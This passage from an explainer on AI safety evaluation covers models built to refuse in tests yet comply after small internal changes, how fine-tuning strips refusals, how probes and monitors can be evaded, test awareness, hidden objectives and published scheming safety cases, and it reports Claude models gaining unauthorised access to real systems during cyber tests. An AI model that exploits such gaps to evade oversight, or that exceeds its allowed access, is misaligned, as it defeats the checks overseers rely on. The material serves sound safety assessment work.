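The team first compared each pair of models without intervening. The dissociated models answered at least 96% of harmless questions and fulfilled no more of the 60 direct harmful requests than the originals did. A probe also failed to distinguish the models in each pair. The team trained it on the original model's activations to tell refusals from compliant replies, then applied it unchanged to both models. In both, its scores ranked one kind of reply above the other almost perfectly, and the average gap between the scores for refusals and compliant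 replies differed by at most 0.002 between the models.

In their main intervention, they used an optimiser to search for a change to the middle layer's activations that would make the model comply. The change was limited to 6% of the activations' usual size, and the optimiser was not given the direction used in training. As a control, they added random changes of the same size. In a separate steering test, they pushed the activations along the direction used in training. Each cell below gives the original model's result first and the dissociated model's second, and the percentages are shares of harmful requests fulfilled.

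| Test | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0%, 0% | 1.7%, 0% | 13.3%, 5.0% |
| Simple jailbreaks | 6.7%, 0% | 0%, 33.3% | 20.0%, 26.7% |
| Optimised internal change | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Random internal change | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Steering | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |

The random changes had little effect, so the dissociated models seem to be weak in particular directions rather than fragile in general. The optimised changes are better evidence than the steering results, which Jiang and colleagues treat only as confirmation because they had trained the models to respond to the steering direction.

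They also copied activations from each dissociated model into its original at the same layer, much like an interchange intervention between two models. The originals then complied with 17%, 55% and 43% of harmful requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own activations. So the altered activations can produce harmful replies even when the rest of the network is the original.

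Finally, the team calculated a "latent vulnerability score", which measures how much harmlessness a reply loses relative to the size of the internal change. At the middle layer, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. The difference was clear for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen its interval included zero.

### Fine-tuning speed as a measurement

A developer releasing a model's weights wants to know what happens when other people train it further. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful examples, four per step, and tested it every five steps on 60 harmful requests. The table shows the step at which each model first fulfilled at least 80% of the requests, averaged over three repetitions, with the original model listed first.

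| Training examples | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the data used to build the models | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |
| From a source not used to build them | 20, 13.3 | 11.7, 5 | 18.3, 5 |

Five is the lowest value the test could have recorded, so the true figures may be lower. The dissociated models started with lower rates of compliance than the originals, so they did not begin with an advantage. They also led on examples from the new source, which suggests they were not just reproducing what they had learned in earlier training.

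This measurement doesn't need a map from activations to variables, so the objections to causal abstraction don't apply. Its results depend on the training examples and settings, though. With examples from the new source, the Llama original lost its safe behaviour sooner than before and the Gemma original later. The measurement is also a poor guide to how well a model resists a determined attacker, because the originals all lost their safe behaviour within about 100 examples, and someone who can find 20 harmful examples can usually find 100. The speed of the loss is more useful as a sign that two models that behave alike differ internally.

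### What the dissociated models establish

Three models refused in tests, and a probe found nothing unusual in them, yet a small internal change would make each one comply. Passing both checks therefore doesn't prove that no small internal change would make a model comply. These three cases don't show how often that inference fails for ordinary models.

Jiang and colleagues began this work by auditing five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the five, Dolphin, served as a control because other developers had trained it from Llama to stop refusing requests. The team did not have a harmful version of each model for comparison, so they steered each model along its own refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of 60 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

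| Model | No change | Optimised change | Random change | Steering | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-RR, hardened against such changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 23 | 15 | 27 | 13 |
| Dolphin | 73 | 92 | 87 | 80 | 83 |

Among the four models trained to refuse, only Qwen differed clearly from its random control, and only under steering, where it fulfilled 16 requests compared with 8 for the control. None came close to the dissociated models. This is mildly reassuring, but four models are too few to show that the problem is rare. Even if they were a random sample of released models, which they are not, the true share of strong cases could be as high as 53%, by the formula for zero failures.

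The audit also has no threshold that separates a dissociated model from an ordinary one. Under the optimised change, the original Qwen 2.5 3B fulfilled 48% of requests and the dissociated Gemma 54%. An auditor who saw only one of these figures could not tell whether that model had been tampered with. The experiment worked because the team could compare each dissociated model with its original, and an auditor of a new model may have no similar baseline.

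The evidence that the models match on behavioural tests is also limited, because the team used only 15 jailbreak prompts. The dissociated Llama fulfilled five of them and the original fulfilled none. That difference could be chance, but it would justify more testing. The team later searched for strings of text that would make each Llama model comply with 25 harmful requests, and succeeded on 52% with the dissociated model and 16% with the original. The search needed access to the network, but any user could type the resulting prompts. So at least one pair seems to differ in behaviour, and a stronger behavioural test could have found the difference.

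How much the audit gap matters depends on who can change the model. If a vendor keeps the weights on its own servers, a user of the example assistant can't alter its activations, and the assistant's refusal rate is still the relevant figure. If the vendor publishes the weights, anyone can alter them. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether quantization affects their models. Their results for random changes suggest that quantization would rarely trigger compliance, but in Kaya's experiments the particular pattern of rounding errors seemed to matter.

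### What probes and interpretability audits add

Santos-Grueiro concludes that telling apart models that behave the same in a test requires information beyond their inputs and outputs. Probes can provide some of that information. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when that year's "sleeper agents" were about to misbehave. Heidari and colleagues' direction for test awareness is another example.

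But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Jiang and colleagues' probe could recognise a compliant reply, but they needed to know how close the model was to giving one, and the activations that might have shown this were elsewhere. At the last token of a harmful request, the dissociated models' middle-layer activations had moved at least 98% of the way from the original model towards an openly harmful one, measured along the line between those two models' average activations. By the final layer they had moved most of the way back, and the models refused. An auditor who had trained a harmful copy for comparison could have measured this without intervening on the suspect model. So the experiment shows that one strong probe failed, but leaves open whether a better-placed one would succeed.

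A flexible probe raises the same problem as a flexible map. A complex probe can memorise its training examples or compute the property itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the network. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and measure its accuracy. Optimising against a known probe can also defeat it. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues (2026), who optimised activations against internal monitors and produced harmful behaviour that the monitors missed. A developer who uses a probe's score during training may do something similar by accident.

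A correct probe also does not predict what the model will do. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments, models refused less often when they had tools, even though their activations still separated harmful from harmless requests. To find out whether what a model recognises affects its behaviour, a developer has to intervene, for example by steering the model away from awareness that it is being tested. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that steering along a probe's direction can mislead in the same way as their false features if that direction happens to control an unrelated output.

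Interpretability audits combine such tools with an investigator's judgement. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for test awareness that a check of the model's words could have missed, but it still relied on a sample of transcripts from one set of scenarios, scored by a judge that can be wrong. A developer can put a statistical limit on how often a given tool would have raised an alarm in similar sessions. To limit how often the mechanism is active, the developer also needs to know how often the tool misses it. The developer can measure that only on models where someone already knows whether the mechanism is active, such as Donnelly and colleagues' model organism for test awareness.

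## A complete assessment of one agent

Suppose the company finds NRW too restrictive and replaces it with a looser rule that lets the assistant send messages after opening files, but only to approved addresses. The company wants to establish that the assistant follows this rule, along with four other claims, before 200 office staff start using it. All numbers in this example are invented.

All five claims are about the same deployed system. It consists of a 4-bit copy of the vendor's model, a fixed system prompt and sampling settings, and a scaffold with tools for opening files and sending messages. Some of the evidence comes from other systems, such as the vendor's 16-bit model.

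| Claim | Type | Object tested | Relation needed | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It messages only approved addresses | Safety | The scaffold's code | Forward simulation, with no other route to the messaging service | Machine-checked proof | Supported |
| It complies with under 0.5% of harmful requests | Rate | The 16-bit model, then the deployed system | A limit on the difference between the two rates | 3,000 tests and a comparison of builds, then 2,000 direct tests | Unsupported at first, then supported under test conditions |
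| It acts the same whether or not it seems to be tested | Hyperproperty, in probabilistic form | The deployed system, with and without test cues | Equal probabilities of each action in tests and in use | 1,500 sessions of each kind | Only a weaker claim supported |
| It returns control within 50 steps | Safety, as a liveness claim with a deadline | The scaffold's code | Forward simulation | Machine-checked proof | Supported once each step has a time limit |
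| It has no hidden objective | Internal mechanism | The 16-bit model | A causal account of the network that also holds for the 4-bit copy | The vendor's audit | Not established |

### The two claims about the scaffold

The engineers prove the claim about addresses from the scaffold's code, so it holds whatever the network does. To make sure the rule isn't vacuous, they also check that messages to approved addresses arrive and that the gate refuses messages to any other address.

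The proof treats an address as a string of characters. If an approved address is a mailing list that forwards to outsiders, the assistant can obey the rule while information leaves the company. If the assistant can edit the file that holds the approved addresses, it can approve a new one itself. The company therefore has to review who receives mail sent to each approved address and let only administrators edit the file.

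For the 50-step claim, the scaffold counts calls to the model and returns control to the user after the fiftieth. But if a tool never responds at step 12, the assistant never reaches step 50 and the user never regains control. The engineers fix this by stopping any step that takes longer than 30 seconds, so the user waits at most 25 minutes. The proof now also depends on the operating system's timer. The engineers test the time limit with a tool built never to respond.

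### Adding the limits for harmful requests

The vendor sent its 16-bit model 3,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from a documented source, and the model complied with none. The zero-failure bound puts its rate of compliance at no more than 0.1%. The company then gave 300 new requests from the same source to both the 16-bit model and the 4-bit copy, and neither complied with any. By the same bound, the copy's rate is at most 1 percentage point higher than the original's. Together these give

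rate for the copy ≤ 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%.

Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, even if the two errors are related. The combined limit therefore holds with at least 90% confidence. To raise that to 95%, the company could calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which increases the combined limit to about 1.3%.

Both figures are above 0.5%, so the evidence doesn't support the claim, although the copy's true rate could still be zero. The company would have done better to ignore the vendor's tests, because its 300 requests to the copy alone give an upper limit of 1% with 95% confidence. If the company had instead compared the builds on especially difficult prompts, it could not have added the two limits, because they would have applied to different distributions of prompts.

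The company needs to test the deployed system directly. About 600 requests without a failure would support a limit of 0.5%. The company decides in advance to send 2,000, and counts a harmful tool call as compliance even if the assistant refuses in words. The assistant complies with three requests. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 0.39%, or 0.48% if the judge misses a fifth of violations, so the claim now passes. If the company had not fixed the number in advance and had instead kept testing until the limit fell below 0.5%, the stated confidence would have been too high.

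This result still comes from tests. In a pilot of 10,000 real sessions, staff make only 40 harmful requests and the assistant complies with none, which puts an upper limit of 7.2% on its compliance rate. The pilot is too small to confirm the 0.5% claim, but it does support the claim that at most 0.03% of sessions like these contain harmful compliance, provided the monitor would have caught any that occurred. This second claim may be more useful to the company because it describes how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

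### Test cues and hidden objectives

To check whether the assistant acts the same when it appears to be under test, the company writes tasks that tempt it to message an unapproved address. The gate blocks these messages but records the attempts. The assistant makes an attempt in 12 of 1,500 sessions with test cues and in 15 of 1,500 without them. When asked separately, copies of the assistant identify 80% of the sessions with cues as tests and 20% of those without, so the cues do affect what it recognises as a test.

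The rate is 0.2 points higher without the cues, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +0.9. The company can claim that removing these cues raises the rate of attempts on these tasks by no more than 0.9 points. It can't claim that the assistant acts the same with and without the cues, because the rate could be about twice as high without them.

The company would have to repeat this comparison with harmful requests to extend the 0.5% claim to real use. If the interval again included a rise of 0.9 points, the total would be about 1.3% and the claim would fail again.

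The last claim is that the model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but conceals. Before auditing the 16-bit model, the vendor's auditors tried their methods on ten model organisms with planted objectives and found eight of the objectives. They then found no hidden objective in the 16-bit model. How much this should reassure the company depends on how likely a hidden objective was before the audit and how often the audit finds one when it exists.

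Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective. If the audit finds 80% of them and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

With only ten model organisms, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is 49%. A detection rate of 50% would leave a 5.3% chance. Objectives that arise in ordinary training may also be harder to find than planted ones, and nobody has audited the 4-bit copy. The company should record this claim as not established. The two proofs about the scaffold hold even if the claim is false.

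### Recording the result as a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The company's case would link each claim to its evidence and record the exact weights, number format, software versions, tools, prompt and intended users. It would also list the assumptions:

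- Only the gate has credentials for the messaging service, and only administrators can edit the approved addresses.
- The operating system enforces the time limit on each step.
- The harmful requests in the test resemble those that staff would make.
- The judge misses no more than a fifth of violations.
- The assistant treats harmful requests in the same way outside tests.

The company should state in the case that it hasn't established the last assumption. Reviewers can then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for an office assistant.

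The case also needs to specify which changes invalidate each part:

| Change | Approved addresses | Harmful requests | Same behaviour in tests | 50 steps | Hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | Stands | Redo | Redo | Stands | Redo |
| New number format or runtime | Stands | Redo | Redo | Stands | Redo |
| New tools or scaffold code | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo | Review |
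| New system prompt or sampling settings | Stands | Redo | Redo | Stands | Review |
| New users | Stands | Redo | Redo | Stands | Review |

"Review" means checking whether the audit covered the new situation. New users matter because they may make different requests, even though the software is the same. The distribution of requests can also change without any decision by the company, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads online.

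Each edit to the prompt means repeating many tests, but the company can automate most of them. With a small paired comparison, the company can quickly reject a bad edit, but it needs the full test to keep making the 0.5% claim. Until that test is complete, the company could require a person to approve each of the assistant's actions.

### How published safety cases handle the step from test to system

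*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) works through a similar case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants a coding agent to write software for its robots. The claim about the agent applies only to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but may not merge it into the product until the company has retested the agent. This list doesn't include number format, so a company that quantized the model would have to decide whether the quantized copy counts as a new version.

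The assessment's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. It divides this risk among branches, allowing 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. The allocations can be added because each possible harm belongs to exactly one branch. Testing alone could not support the 1 in 40,000 figure, because the zero-failure bound would require about 120,000 three-month trials without harm, or 30,000 years of operation.

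RobotCorp's case therefore relies on several layers of protection, including code review and physical limits on the robots. A company can multiply the layers' failure rates only if the layers fail independently. Barrett and colleagues list a possible shared cause of failure within the code review as a serious unresolved objection, and most of the evidence has yet to be gathered. They conclude that the case could support funding more safety work, but not yet deploying the agent.

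Barrett and colleagues had hoped to reuse a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. But the case assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. They recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component and state the conditions under which it holds, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries.

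An earlier review of the DeepMind case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that the case didn't specify whether the "model" included a scaffold, tools or long-term memory. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the same claim about deployment. The case also didn't explain what future behaviour would invalidate it.

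Anthropic's (2025) pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 is more explicit about what would invalidate its conclusion. It lists the claims the conclusion depends on, with an example of what would undermine each. The list does not include a change of number format or serving software. Anthropic judged that the report also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, has a similar list. Nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs at least a partial new audit before wide use. The exception is a small "patch" that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic has good reason to think won't substantially change the relevant behaviour. The second condition is essential because fine-tuning with little compute can still change behaviour a lot. When Chen and colleagues combined fine-tuning on only ten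 harmless examples with 4-bit quantization, an older model gave far more harmful answers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questioned several steps in Anthropic's argument. METR thought the model might have changed too much since Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to offer much assurance about the new one. It was also concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened the tests. Anthropic hadn't specified how much misaligned behaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals, METR noted. Part of METR's confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident, rather than from the tests.

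Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI often treat a system as safe because its developer found no faults at deployment. Aircraft makers test their aircraft too, but their safety arguments also depend on decisions made throughout design and development. In the example, the gate and the step limit are decisions of this kind, and they support the two strongest verdicts.

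Software can help track which system the evidence came from. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a record that links each safety claim to its test logs, the test conditions and a cryptographic hash of the tested file. A 4-bit copy has a different hash, so an automated check could block its release until someone tests it or justifies applying the original results to it.

Rules for combining these records need as much care as the records themselves. Zhao suggests that if two image classifiers are 80% and 60% accurate under attack, a conservative estimate for a system that combines their votes is 60%. But the two might fail on entirely different images. The first would then fail on 20% of the images and the second on another 40%, so both would be right on only 40%, and the combined system could be wrong on all the rest.

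Keeping the whole safety case up to date is also difficult. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points to the volume of new evidence from live systems and the lack of reliable tools for revising arguments when a system's behaviour changes.

### Common mistakes in reading evaluation reports

Most mistakes come from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for a broader one. The right-hand column gives a sign to look for.

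| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Reading "none found" as "none" | A count of zero without the number of trials, an upper limit or the detector's miss rate |
| Applying a result to a different system | A model name without the version, number format, safeguards or scaffold |
| Treating a refusal as a safe action | Scores based only on the final message, although the system can use tools |
| Treating an average as a limit for every case | One overall score without results by topic, language or type of attack |
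| Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" | A significance test without an interval |
| Assuming that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | No comparison with and without test cues, and no data from real use |
| Comparing attack rates that mean different things | No number of attempts per request, or different judges |
| Treating a readable signal as a cause of behaviour | A probe's accuracy without an intervention or a control |
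| Extending a proof to the whole system | A proof without a list of assumptions and excluded routes |

Only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a review by Bean and colleagues cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend more on the number of attempts than on the model. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so one evaluator could report 1% and another 63% for the same system.

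Products built on the same model can also have different safeguards. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. A low rate of dangerous answers from Fable 5 is therefore no evidence that Mythos 5 would refuse the same requests.

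A search can miss cases even when it covers a lot of data. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A reader of the July announcement would have needed to know how Anthropic chose the transcripts, as well as how many it searched, to judge whether three was the full number.
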